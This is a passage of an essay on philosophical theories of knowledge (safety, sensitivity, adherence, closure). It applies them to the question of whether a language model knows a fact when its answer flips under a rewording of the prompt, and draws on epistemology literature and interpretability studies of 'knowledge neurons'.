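# Safety and sensitivity conditions on knowledge, tested by changing a language model's prompt

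## Knowledge, luck and a language model's answers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give different answers to one question when only its wording changes. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, give this pair as an illustration, without naming a model that behaves so. (Nobody need suppose that a leading model of 2026 would stumble over Germany. The example stands in for harder questions.)

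If a schoolchild correctly wrote that Berlin is the capital of Germany, a teacher would assume the child knew it, but would begin to doubt this on seeing Hamburg given as the capital two lines later. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, offers two ways to make that doubt precise, both attempts to exclude luck from knowledge. Many epistemologists hold that a true belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false, a condition they call safety. Sensitivity, an earlier proposal that most epistemologists now reject, requires that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false.

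### True by luck

William flips a coin and, on no particular basis, feels certain that it will land tails. It does. His belief was true, but he was guessing, and hardly anyone would say that he knew. *The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this case to show why philosophers have usually thought that knowledge requires justification, a proper basis for the belief, as well as true belief.

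Requiring justification handles William's case, but it does not rule out luck. Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a clock at noon, sees that it reads noon, and believes that it is noon. The clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true, and the person has as good a reason for it as anyone who consults a clock. The usual view, repeated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, is that the belief is still not knowledge, because it is true by luck.

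Edmund Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, made such cases famous. In one of them Smith has good reason to think that Jones will get a certain job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he too, without knowing it, is carrying ten coins. The coins in Smith's pocket make the conclusion true, while the coins in Jones's pocket led him to believe it. (The pattern is much older than Gettier. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described people who take a mirage for water and then, on reaching the spot, find real water under a rock.)

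Philosophers call this epistemic luck. Some luck in how a person comes to hold a belief doesn't prevent it from being knowledge, though. Someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and reads it learns many truths they would otherwise have missed. They were lucky to get a good source, but they still know what they learned from it. Something similar seems to hold for a language model. It may be raffle luck that the model's training text included a sentence about Berlin, but if a user happened to type the wording that brings out the answer "Berlin", that looks more like the luck of reading a stopped clock at the right time.

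A belief can be true by luck even when it was very likely to be true. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) considers a person who believes, purely because of the long odds, that their national lottery ticket has lost. The belief is almost certain to be true, but Pritchard, a leading defender of safety, denies that it is knowledge, because it would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. A person who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because the newspaper takes care to print the right numbers. If Pritchard is right, a model's high score on a test of facts does not by itself show that the model knows any of them.

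There may also be an undemanding sense of "know" in which none of this matters. A teacher who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may count the students who answer "Vienna". A model that outputs "Berlin" knows the capital of Germany in that sense, or comes close to it. Most philosophers who accept this sense think there is also a stronger one, and the argument over fragile answers is about that one.

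### Possible worlds and counterfactuals

To say that a belief could easily have been false is to compare what happened with what might have happened. Philosophers usually describe such comparisons in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and the actual world is one of them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds*, John owns two dogs and no other pets. All his pets are mammals, but he could have had a canary, so there is a possible world in which one of his pets is a bird. There may also be a possible world in which he keeps a dragon, but it differs from ours much more than the world with the canary does.

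Epistemologists rely heavily on this difference in distance. A mistake in a world barely different from the actual one counts against knowledge, but one in a remote world, such as a world where a demon deceives everybody about everything, normally does not.

A counterfactual conditional is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: if Suzy hadn't thrown the rock, the window wouldn't have shattered. David Lewis gave the most influential account of these statements in 1973, and Arregui (2025) takes it as her starting point in *Counterfactuals*. Roughly, the conditional is true if the window stays whole in the worlds where Suzy doesn't throw the rock and everything else is as close to our world as that change permits. A possible world where she keeps the rock but a freak hailstorm breaks the window doesn't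 count, because it differs from ours more than it has to.

The belief formed by looking at the stopped clock meets neither condition. It is not safe, because the person could easily have looked up ten minutes later and falsely believed that it was noon. It is also not sensitive, because the person looking at that clock would have believed that it was noon even if it had not been.

### From prompt to answer

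A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Most of its training adjusts the weights until the function predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. Further rounds of training then adjust them so that the model answers questions. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, whatever the user types.

The input to the function is the prompt: the user's question, together with any instructions that the operator has placed before it and whatever has passed earlier in the conversation. The output is a probability for every word in the model's vocabulary, as a candidate for the next place in the text. (Strictly, the units are often fragments of words.) A separate step then chooses one of them. It can take the most probable word every time, which engineers call greedy decoding, or it can draw at random in proportion to the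 probabilities. The chosen word joins the text and the function runs again on the longer text, until it produces a marker that ends the answer. So the probability of a whole answer, made up of the words a₁ to aₙ, given a prompt x, is a product:

P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Suppose the model assigns Berlin a probability of 0.90 and Hamburg 0.02 after the short wording, but Berlin 0.40 and Hamburg 0.45 after the long wording. With greedy decoding, it answers Berlin to the first and Hamburg to the second every time. If it instead draws its answer at random according to these probabilities, it answers Hamburg to the short wording about once in fifty tries and Berlin to the long wording about twice in five. An answer can therefore change because the prompt changed or because the draw came out differently. It could also have been different if the company had trained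 the model on different text, which would have produced different weights.

In the Berlin and Hamburg case, the model has the same weights both times, so whatever it has stored about Germany was also there when it gave the wrong answer. A changed answer is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing, though it may be good evidence that the model does not reliably use the information when it answers.

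### What there is to assess

When a user asks a language model for the capital of Germany, at least three things might be called knowledge, and people discussing whether "the AI knows" easily shift from one to another. The first is the model's state, meaning whatever carries information about Germany's capital in the weights or in the intermediate values computed between prompt and answer. The second is the single answer, "Berlin", that the model gives on this occasion. The third is the belief that the user forms on reading it.

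The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher, which Pritchard retells for his own purpose, illustrates the same distinctions in a human being. The teacher gives excellent lessons on evolution because her job requires it, but she believes none of what she teaches. What she tells the class is true and agrees with expert opinion. Pritchard accepts that her pupils can and should rely on it, though he thinks they would feel betrayed if they learned that she didn't believe it. Judging what she herself believes or knows therefore settles very little about her statements or what her pupils come to know.

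A user who reads "Berlin" and then checks an atlas has a belief that no longer depends on how they phrased the question, even if the model's answer did. A user who trusts the answer without checking is at greater risk of error, since they might easily have typed the other wording and believed the answer was Hamburg. Pritchard's thesis is about this second user. He argues that the outputs of generative AI are generally reliable but unsafe, so people cannot gain knowledge by trusting them with no other support. He allows that people who check what they read can learn from them.

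Safety is a condition on beliefs, so applying it to a language model itself requires the model to have beliefs, and whether it does is disputed. Pritchard says that it does not, because it imitates human reasoning without understanding the language it outputs, and what cannot understand a claim cannot believe it. In this respect, he puts the model closer to a thermometer than to a liar. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives what it calls the easiest argument on the other side. Models can answer what the capital of France is, so people naturally take them to know it, and since knowing something involves believing it, models have beliefs. That argument may be fair elsewhere, but it cannot help decide whether a fragile answer is knowledge, because it assumes that models know things.

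Defining belief in terms of confidence avoids the circle. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats a model's confidence, measured as a probability, as its degree of belief. It reports that confidence is high when the model receives evidence that fits the question and low when the evidence is irrelevant. Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing a proposition when it assigns that proposition high confidence relative to the rival answers. This definition is workable, but it does not settle which measurement gives the model's belief when different wordings produce different results. In the invented figures above, the model strongly favours Berlin after the short wording but leans slightly towards Hamburg after the long one.

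This section assumes, for the sake of argument, that a language model has something enough like belief to assess. If a model has no beliefs, it has no knowledge in the stronger sense, whether or not its answers change when a prompt is reworded, and rewording experiments have no bearing on what it knows. Readers who reject the assumption can still follow most of the reasoning by substituting the user's belief for the model's.

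### Two ambiguous words, and the argument

"Safety" here has only its epistemological meaning, which has little to do with its usual meaning in writing about AI, the prevention of harm. A chatbot that always gave correct instructions for making a poison could be a safe source of information in this sense and still be a dangerous product.

"Sensitivity" is worse, since it can mean either a merit or a defect. A good thermometer is sensitive to the temperature because its reading would have been different had the room been colder. A thermometer whose reading changed when someone repainted the case would also be sensitive, but that would be a defect. Engineers who write about the "prompt sensitivity" of language models mean the second kind. So does Pritchard when he calls generative AI "very sensitive" to tiny changes in the pixels of an image, which are undetectable to the human eye and may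 turn an accurate description into a wildly wrong one. The term "prompt fragility" avoids the ambiguity and leaves "sensitivity" for the dependence of a belief on the fact.

With the vocabulary in place, the case against the model's knowing that Berlin is the capital takes three lines:

1. Knowledge requires safety.
2. An answer that flips under a trivial rewording is unsafe.
3. So such an answer is not knowledge.

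The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to credit the model with knowledge has to reject one of them. Pritchard, Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa have all defended versions of the first premise, though other philosophers have offered counterexamples. An experiment can partly support the second by showing that the answer flips, but it takes further argument to show that the flipped case is near enough to the actual one to count against knowledge, and that the model reached Hamburg in the same way as it reached Berlin.

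Berlin is the capital of Germany whichever wording the user types, so the belief that Berlin is the capital is true in both cases. After the long wording, the model has a different belief, about Hamburg (if it has beliefs at all). If safety concerns only whether the belief about Berlin could easily have been false, the change of answer does not make that belief unsafe, and the second premise holds only on some broader definition of safety.

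## The safety and sensitivity conditions

Whether the Hamburg answer counts against the Berlin answer depends on how the conditions are defined. Philosophers have revised the definitions repeatedly since the 1980s, usually because an earlier version gave the wrong result in some simple case.

### Nozick's four conditions

Robert Nozick published the best-known version of sensitivity in 1981, as part of a definition of knowledge. (Fred Dretske had proposed something close to it about ten years earlier.) Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint of that work, gives four conditions for a person S to know a proposition p:

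1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

Nozick tests condition 3, sensitivity, on a case like Gettier's. Two people are in his office. He has good evidence that the first owns a Ford, and concludes that someone in the office owns one. The first person doesn't, but the second, a stranger, does. If nobody in the office had owned a Ford, Nozick would still have believed that somebody did, on the same evidence, so he doesn't know that someone in the office owns one.

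Philosophers now call condition 4 adherence. It requires that S would also believe p in nearby cases where p is still true, while the first two conditions require only that p is true and that S believes it. Nozick imagines a man floating in a tank while scientists stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. The man meets condition 3, because he wouldn't believe this if he were outside the tank. But he fails condition 4, because the scientists could as easily have left him in the tank and made him believe he was somewhere else.

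In another of Nozick's examples, borrowed from Gilbert Harman, somebody kills a dictator. The newspapers report the death in their first edition and then all falsely deny it. One person misses every denial and goes on believing the truth. Nozick concludes that this person doesn't know the dictator is dead, because he would have dropped the belief, like everyone else, if he had read a denial.

If a model asked for the capital of Germany answers Berlin to one wording and Hamburg to another, it most obviously fails adherence, because Berlin is the capital both times but the model answers Berlin only once. It would also fail adherence if it had answered the second wording with "I don't know."

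Nozick had to amend both conditions because of a grandmother. She sees her grandson on a visit and can tell that he is well. If he had been ill or dead, the family would have told her that he was well to spare her feelings, and she would have believed them. She would therefore have held the belief even if it had been false, yet she clearly knows that he is well when he is standing in front of her. The trouble is that she would have formed the false belief in a different way, from what the family said and not from looking at him. Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, gives the amended versions, in which M is the method that S actually used:

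- 3a. If p were false and S used M to settle whether p, S would not believe, via M, that p.
- 4a. If p were true and S used M to settle whether p, S would believe, via M, that p.

Her belief is sensitive when we hold her method fixed, because if her grandson had been ill and she had taken a good look at him, she wouldn't have thought him well.

### Narrow and method-wide safety

In 1999 Ernest Sosa proposed replacing Nozick's conditions 3 and 4 with a conditional that runs the other way: if S were to believe that p, p would be true. The grandmother makes trouble for this too, so its defenders also hold the method fixed. That gives narrow safety:

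**Narrow safety:** in every nearby case in which S believes that p by method M, p is true.

A broader version also covers the other beliefs that the method might have produced:

A belief that S forms by method M is **method-wide safe** if, in every nearby case where S uses M to form a belief on the same question, the belief formed there is true, whatever its content.

To put this in symbols, let N be the set of nearby cases, including the actual one, let Q be the set of possible answers to the question, and let B(q) mean that S believes q by method M. Then

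- narrow safety: for every case w in N, if B(p) holds in w, p is true in w;
- method-wide safety: for every case w in N and every answer q in Q, if B(q) holds in w, q is true in w.

Any belief that has method-wide safety also has narrow safety, because p is one of the answers in Q, but the reverse doesn't hold. The belief that Berlin is the capital has narrow safety however erratic the model is, but it lacks method-wide safety if the model could easily have answered Hamburg by the same method. The second premise of the argument against the model therefore needs the broader definition, method-wide safety.

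Sosa's formula covers only the believed proposition, p. Williamson's statements of safety vary, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of them covers any proposition close to p that the person believes on a similar basis. Pritchard also extends safety to other propositions.

It isn't obvious how many of a method's beliefs the safety condition should cover. It could cover every belief that the method produces, on any subject. The encyclopedia describes Pat, who draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card says that oranges are fruits, and the next says that America is a province of Australia. Pat doesn't seem to know even that oranges are fruits, and this broad version of safety would explain why. But Grundmann (2020), in *Saving safety from counterexamples*, points out that it may make knowledge too hard to get. Suppose that you see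 a cup on the table, and that someone might easily have left a fake spoon beside it. Your eyesight could then easily have given you a false belief about a spoon, so on this version you wouldn't know that there is a cup.

Considering only answers to the same question avoids this result, because "there is a spoon" doesn't answer whether there is a cup. The drawback is that Pat's belief about oranges then passes unless the hat also contains a false card about oranges. This matters little in rewording experiments, since all the wordings ask the same question.

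Defenders of safety also disagree about how much error to tolerate. Sosa and Williamson allow no false belief in any nearby case. Pritchard allows none in the very closest cases but a few in those slightly further off. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 99 wordings out of 100. The answer is unsafe by Sosa's and Williamson's standard if the hundredth wording is nearby at all. It may still be safe by Pritchard's standard, depending on how close that wording is to the one the user typed, rather than how rare it is.

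None of them requires the person to keep the belief. Someone who sees a car coming might easily have been looking at a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car, but their actual belief is still safe. A model that answered Berlin to one wording and declined to answer the other would also have a safe answer, though it would fail adherence.

### Why safety and sensitivity come apart

Sensitivity and Sosa's formula look like the same claim stated backwards. With ¬ for "not" and □→ for the counterfactual "if it were that …, it would be that …", they are:

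- sensitivity: ¬p □→ ¬B(p)
- safety: B(p) □→ p

In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A". Inferring one from the other is called contraposition. David Lewis used an example to show that it fails for counterfactuals. Olga went to a party, and Boris stayed away only to avoid her. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But the contrapositive, "if Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone", is false, because Boris would have gone if Olga had not.

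In Sosa's rubbish chute case, a belief is safe but not sensitive. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a chute he knows is in good repair, and believes the bag will soon be in the basement. He would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged, so his belief is not sensitive. But bags don't easily snag in such a chute, so the belief is safe. Most people would say that he knows where the bag is going. If they are right, sensitivity is not necessary for knowledge.

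A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a case from Alvin Goldman in which Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to read 38°C correctly. In the closest case where her temperature is not 38°C, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her belief is sensitive. In another close case, nobody distracts her and she believes a false reading, so her belief is not safe.

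Sensitivity depends only on the closest cases in which p is false, however remote they are, while safety depends on every nearby case in which the person holds the belief, but no remote ones. The case in which the bag snags is too remote to affect safety. Mary's false reading is close enough to affect safety, but the sensitivity of her belief depends only on the case in which her son interrupts, which is closer.

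Rewording a question doesn't test sensitivity, because it doesn't change the fact the question is about. To test sensitivity, one would have to work out what the model would have answered if Germany had kept its capital in Bonn.

### Closure

If you know that it is raining in Paris, and deduce that it is raining somewhere in France, you know that too. The general principle is that a person who knows p, knows that p entails q, and on that basis comes to believe q, thereby knows q. Philosophers call it closure, since deduction never takes a person outside what they know. (As usual, the details of the formulation are harder than the idea.)

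Sensitivity conflicts with closure, and Nozick accepted the conflict. He considers his own belief that he is awake and sitting on a chair in Jerusalem. If it were false, he would be standing up, or asleep, or in a neighbouring town, and he wouldn't believe it, so the belief is sensitive. That belief entails that he is not floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri, with scientists feeding him the illusion of Jerusalem. But if he were in the tank, he would still believe that he wasn't, so this second belief is not sensitive. By his own account, then, he knows that he is in Jerusalem but doesn't know that he is not in the tank.

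Nozick thought this was the right result. He agreed with the sceptic that nobody can know they are not in such a tank, but he denied that it follows that nobody knows where they are sitting. Many philosophers found this combination hard to believe, though it offered an explanation of why scepticism is so tempting.

Saul Kripke's objection, which he published in 2011, uses a case with no sceptical scenario in it. Henry drives through a county full of fake barns, mere façades that look like barns from the road. For some reason nobody there can make a red fake. Henry looks at a real barn, which is red, and if it had not been there, a fake of some other colour would have stood in its place. Consider two of his beliefs:

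- "There is a red barn there." If it had been false, Henry would have been looking at a fake of another colour, and he would not have believed that it was a red barn. The belief is sensitive.
- "There is a barn there." If it had been false, Henry would have been looking at the same fake, and he would have believed that it was a barn. The belief is not sensitive.

On Nozick's account, Henry may know that there is a red barn in front of him, but he can't know that there is a barn. This is much harder to accept than the claim that we can't know we aren't in a tank, and is one of the main reasons most epistemologists gave up the sensitivity condition.

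*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* still defends the sensitivity condition, but applies it to the person's reasons, which must be ones that wouldn't hold if the belief weren't true. It claims that this version keeps closure. In Henry's case, the reason for both beliefs is presumably that he seems to see a red barn. If there had been no barn, he would have seen a fake of another colour and lacked that reason, so it supports both beliefs equally well.

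Safety is easier to reconcile with closure than sensitivity is. Suppose S safely believes p and deduces q from it. In every nearby case in which S believes q through this deduction, p is true, so q is true too. But this argument works only if S's basis for q includes the basis for p, as Williamson requires. In *Closure failures for safety*, Murphy (2005) argues against Sosa that safety also violates closure in some cases.

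The red barn case shows how closure could fail under safety. If Henry's method is to look at buildings from the road, his belief "there is a red barn there" is narrowly safe, because no fake is red. His belief "there is a barn there" is not, because he could easily have looked at a fake and believed it was a barn. To restore closure, a defender must say that Henry's method for the second belief was to deduce it from the first. So closure holds under safety as long as one is careful about what counts as the same method.

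### Necessary truths

A necessary truth is true in every possible world, and most philosophers think mathematical truths are necessary. A belief in a necessary truth can't be tested for sensitivity, because there is no possible case in which that truth is false. Nozick admitted that condition 3 can't be a condition on knowing such truths.

Narrow safety has the opposite problem, since every belief in a necessary truth meets it automatically. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two equations to believe, 42 × 17 = 714 or 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, and ends up believing the first, which is true. There is no nearby case in which the person falsely believes that 42 × 17 = 714, so the belief is narrowly safe, even though the person obviously doesn't know it.

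The method-wide version gives the right verdict. The person used the coin to decide which of the two equations to believe, and could easily have believed the false one by the same method. But this repair works only if the question is stated correctly. If the question were only "What is 42 × 17?", the coin would never have led to a wrong answer to it. There may be no general rule for choosing between such descriptions, but in a rewording experiment the researcher sets the question in advance.

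Language models are often tested on arithmetic. If a model answers 714 to one wording of the multiplication and 724 to another, its belief in 714 is perfectly safe under narrow safety, even if it picked the number at random. Geography is little different in practice, because Berlin could not easily have failed to be the capital. For settled facts, narrow safety therefore reveals almost nothing about how the model arrived at its answer. Anyone who wants to use safety to criticise fragile answers has good reason, independent of language models, to adopt the method-wide version.

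### Knowledge without safety?

The first premise of the argument against the model was that knowledge requires safety. Critics of this premise usually describe someone who came close to being wrong but still seems to know.

Juan Comesaña's Halloween party is the most discussed of these cases. Andy is giving a party at a house that is hard to find, so he posts Judy at a crossroads to direct guests down the left road. He doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to Adam's house, down the right road. One guest seriously considers disguising himself as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells him that the party is down the left road, and he believes her. The guest seems to know where the party is. But he could easily have worn the disguise, and then Judy would have told him the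 same thing and his belief would have been false.

Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh offer a similar case. A man pours himself a glass of water and correctly judges that he is drinking pure water. The person beside him has just won the lottery. Had she lost, she would have slipped a tasteless toxin into his glass, and he would have made the same judgement and been wrong. Neta and Rohrbaugh think that he knows his water is pure, because nothing has actually gone wrong. In both cases the person might easily have held the same belief falsely, so the cases, if they succeed, count against narrow safety as well as method-wide safety.

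Bogardus (2012) replies in *Knowledge Under Threat* that the danger had passed by the time these people formed their beliefs. He compares them to someone who finds a gas mask just before poison gas fills the room. That person was in danger a minute ago but can now breathe safely. The guest who reaches the crossroads looking nothing like Michael is no longer at risk of being misled, and once the lottery is won, nobody will poison the water.

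Bogardus, however, rejects safety because of a case where the danger is still present. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office, near a radioactive isotope that may decay at any moment. When it does, the clock will freeze at 8:22. Smith arrives at 8:22, before the isotope has decayed, and forms her belief about the time by reading the clock. The clock is working perfectly, and Bogardus thinks she obviously knows the time. Yet the isotope could easily have decayed a little earlier, and if she had then arrived at 8:21 or 8:24, she would have falsely believed it was 8:22.

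McBride (2017), in *Safety*, also argues that the Halloween guest's belief is safe, because once the guest has decided against the disguise, he doesn't wear it in any close case. McBride then changes the story so that the guest tosses a coin to decide. The disguise is now a close possibility even though the coin ruled it out, and McBride finds it more natural to say that the guest doesn't know. He gives the same verdict on Neta and Rohrbaugh's drinker and on Smith, saying that their beliefs are unsafe and that they don't know. Readers who are confident that Smith knows the time won't be persuaded.

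Other defenders claim that the person would have been using a different method in the case where they go wrong. This works only if methods can differ in ways that the person can't detect. Williamson holds that they can, and that drinking pure water and drinking doctored water are different bases for believing that one's water is pure. The poisoned glass is then irrelevant to whether the man's actual belief is safe. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Is Safety in Danger?*, answers Bogardus along these lines with a principle for distinguishing methods by external circumstances. Grundmann agrees that one may sometimes hold outside conditions fixed, but adds that one can't choose whichever conditions give the desired answer. Suppose a clock works for only one minute a day, and you happen to read it during that minute. Grundmann denies that you know the time, because you meant to rely on a clock that works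 all day.

Baumann doubts that anyone can tell methods apart without relying on whether the resulting beliefs are true. In his example, two robbers, Gottit and Nogood, each wear a perfect mask of the other when they rob the local bank. Frank sees what looks like Nogood leaving the bank. Then the mask slips, which it has never done before, and Frank sees that the robber is Gottit. He knows that it is Gottit, but he could easily have seen Nogood in his Gottit mask and believed the same thing. A defender of safety could reply that looking at Gottit's face and looking at a mask of it are different methods. Baumann answers that the only relevant difference seems to be that one belief is true and the other false. If that were enough to make the methods different, every true belief would be safe.

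Someone who wants to credit the model with knowledge may similarly say that it used one method for the short wording of the prompt and another for the long one. This claim needs some support other than the fact that the second answer was wrong.

Williamson's more radical response is that one may have to decide whether a person knows something before one can decide which cases are similar enough to matter. Bogardus observes that nobody can refute such a condition with a counterexample, since anyone who judges that Smith knows will also judge that no case of error is similar enough to count. But a critic also could not use the condition to show that a model lacks knowledge, because the critic would have to decide that the model doesn't know before counting the Hamburg answer against it.

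The counterexamples have changed some philosophers' minds, but they don't settle the matter. Sosa, who did as much as anyone to popularise safety, no longer holds that it is necessary for knowledge. The Halloween guest case is the weakest reason to follow him, since Bogardus's reply about timing seems right. Smith's clock is harder to explain away, and a defender of safety who grants that Smith knows needs a principled reason to hold the state of the clock fixed.

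### Probability and explanation

Sherrilyn Roush kept Nozick's idea of tracking but replaced his counterfactuals with conditional probabilities. In her 2005 account, S tracks p when P(¬B(p) | ¬p) and P(B(p) | p) are both high, meaning that S is unlikely to believe p if p is false and likely to believe it if p is true. She adds a clause under which people also know what they deduce from things they know, which restores closure.

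Her second probability corresponds to adherence, and one could estimate it for a language model by counting. If a model answers Berlin to 95 out of 100 equally likely wordings, the estimate is 0.95. Tracking is therefore a matter of degree on her account, whereas safety in Sosa's or Williamson's form can fail because of a single nearby error.

Roush also gives a counterexample to safety as a complete account of knowledge. A fairy godmother makes all of a person's beliefs true, however badly the person reasons. The beliefs are all safe, but they are hardly knowledge. McBride can accept this because he claims only that safety is necessary for knowledge, not sufficient.

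Explanationists think that to know something is to believe it because it is true. In their view, what matters is the explanation of the actual belief, and all these conditions are wrong to focus on nearby errors, which are at most evidence about that explanation. Bogardus has defended this position in later work with Will Perrin. It accounts for both clock cases. Smith believes that it is 8:22 because it is 8:22 and her clock is working. The person who looks at Russell's stopped clock believes that it is noon because the clock stopped there, not because it is noon.

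The rubbish chute case is less straightforward, because the bag's arrival is still in the future and so can't explain Ernie's belief. Explanationists usually reply that a common explanation is enough, and that the chute's good condition explains both why Ernie believes the bag will arrive and why it does. If explanationism is correct, a critic of the model has to show that Berlin's being the capital does not explain why the model answered Berlin this time. It is not enough to show that the model would have answered Hamburg if the prompt had been worded differently.

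The table sets out the four conditions that bear most directly on experiments with prompts.

| Condition | What varies | What stays fixed | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The fact: take the closest cases in which p is false | The method | S still believes p |
| Adherence | Anything that could easily have been different while p stays true | The method and the truth of p | S does not believe p |
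| Narrow safety | Anything that could easily have been different, including whether p is true | The method and the belief that p | p is false |
| Method-wide safety | Anything that could easily have been different, including which answer S believes | The method and the question | S believes any false answer |

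## Which changes of prompt count as nearby cases

The three-line argument against the model moves straight from a flip to a lack of safety. With the missing premises put in, it reads:

1. An answer is knowledge only if it has method-wide safety.
2. If the user had typed the long wording, the model would have answered Hamburg, which is false.
3. The long wording asks the same question as the short one.
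4. The model would have used the same method on the long wording as it used on the short one.
5. The case in which the user types the long wording is nearby.
6. So the answer Berlin lacks method-wide safety.
7. So it is not knowledge.

Critics of safety reject line 1. Line 2 is easy to check, since a researcher can give the same weights the other prompt and read the answer. Line 3 is true by design in most rewording experiments. A defender of the model can deny either line 4 or line 5 while accepting every recorded change of answer.

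### What a flip breaches

Berlin is the capital whichever wording the user types, so a change of answer between wordings can't violate narrow safety. The table shows what follows from three possible answers to the long wording, assuming that the model answered Berlin to the short wording, that it used the same method both times, and that the long-wording case is nearby.

| Answer to the long wording | Adherence | Narrow safety | Method-wide safety |
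|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Met | Met | Met |
| "I don't know" | Not met | Met | Met |
| Hamburg | Not met | Met | Not met |

*Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) defines safety without mentioning a method. It requires only that the belief is true in all the closest worlds where the agent holds it. The model that switches to Hamburg meets this condition too, so it still has narrow safety even if we stop holding the method fixed.

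A critic does better to rely on method-wide safety than on adherence. Under adherence, a model that answered "I don't know" to the long wording would also lack knowledge, which seems too strict. To rely on method-wide safety, the critic has to defend the claim that the model uses the same method for both wordings.

### One method or two

The lies Nozick's grandmother might have heard from her family don't count against what she knows by looking, because believing them would have meant using a different method. A defender of the model would like to rule out the long wording of the prompt for the same reason.

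Which prompts count as nearby cases depends on how finely one describes the method. If the method is just "using this model to answer this question", then two wordings of the question use the same method, but so does any other prompt that asks it, including one that buries it in a page of gibberish. Unless the standard of closeness excludes such prompts, almost any model will know almost nothing, because somebody can usually find a prompt that makes it fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with eyesight. Suppose I look at a pencil on my desk, then walk backwards until it is a blur and I am only guessing. If "looking at it" counts as one method throughout, my bad guesses from across the room count against the belief I formed at the desk, even though that belief was obviously knowledge.

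Describing the method as "answering this exact string of characters" is too fine, because it would make every correct answer to a settled question safe, however poor the process behind it. With greedy decoding, a model with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same string, and Berlin is always the capital, so the method never produces an error. The masked bank robbers case had the same problem, since a fine enough distinction between methods made every true belief safe.

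Epistemologists call the choice between such descriptions the generality problem, and Williamson concedes that it also arises for safety. Nozick would have ruled out many fine distinctions between methods, because he thought that any difference must be accessible to the person using them. It's hard to see what that would mean for a language model, and Williamson and Pritchard reject the requirement even for people. Williamson goes as far as treating seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf as different bases for belief.

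By that standard, the model may well answer the two wordings on different bases. But this gives the defender limited help, because Williamson also counts errors that a person makes on a similar basis. When two prompts contain the same question in nearly the same words, and the model's weights are the same, the bases seem clearly similar.

The defender's best hope is to look inside the model for a difference that doesn't depend on which answer was wrong. Several groups have searched for "knowledge neurons", single units whose activity affects how probable the model makes the answer about a particular fact. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) located these neurons separately for several wordings of each fact, then suppressed or enhanced them. The neurons located from a given wording strongly affected the answer to that wording. But for the facts that the paper classes as inconsistent knowledge,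 the neurons depended on the wording rather than the fact. A model may even have several routes to one answer. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023), some neurons carried the same fact, so only one of them had to be active for a model to complete "The capital of Tanzania is" with Dodoma.

Other evidence points towards a shared process. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to a particular person or place whatever the prompt asks about it. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. When the researchers reversed that neuron's activity and tripled it, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. They also found stable neurons for the FBI under its acronym and for Paris in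 several languages. But the effects were weaker in the other six models they tested, and they checked spelling and language variations for only a few names. Recognising Obama is also only one step in answering a question about him.

Neither kind of result settles how many methods a model has. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) used the same kind of search on grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "these" and "books". In the older model BERT, the neurons for grammar were mostly in the topmost layers, as were the neurons for facts, so their position is not evidence of a separate store of facts. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) adds that a search using a single wording may find the wrong neurons, because models perform very differently on different wordings.

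The claim that ordinary rewordings engage one method is therefore reasonable but uncertain. People presumably also process two wordings of a question a little differently, and we don't usually say that they used two methods. Still, a defender might be right that two wordings of a particular question engage different methods. That could happen if the model completes the short wording from a phrase that occurs thousands of times in its training text, but handles the long wording by some other, worse process.

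Whether a finer description of the model's method would let the Berlin answer count as knowledge depends on how good the method is. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a program that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays partly from the space above the patient's shoulders, which happened to differ between the two collections of images used to train it. In Russell's stopped-clock case, the method is normally fine, and the problem is that the clock has stopped. When the X-ray program is right, the luck is in the method itself, and describing that method more finely only makes the fault clearer. Repeating a memorised phrase is a better method, because people write that Berlin is the capital of Germany largely because it is true.

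### Four standards of closeness

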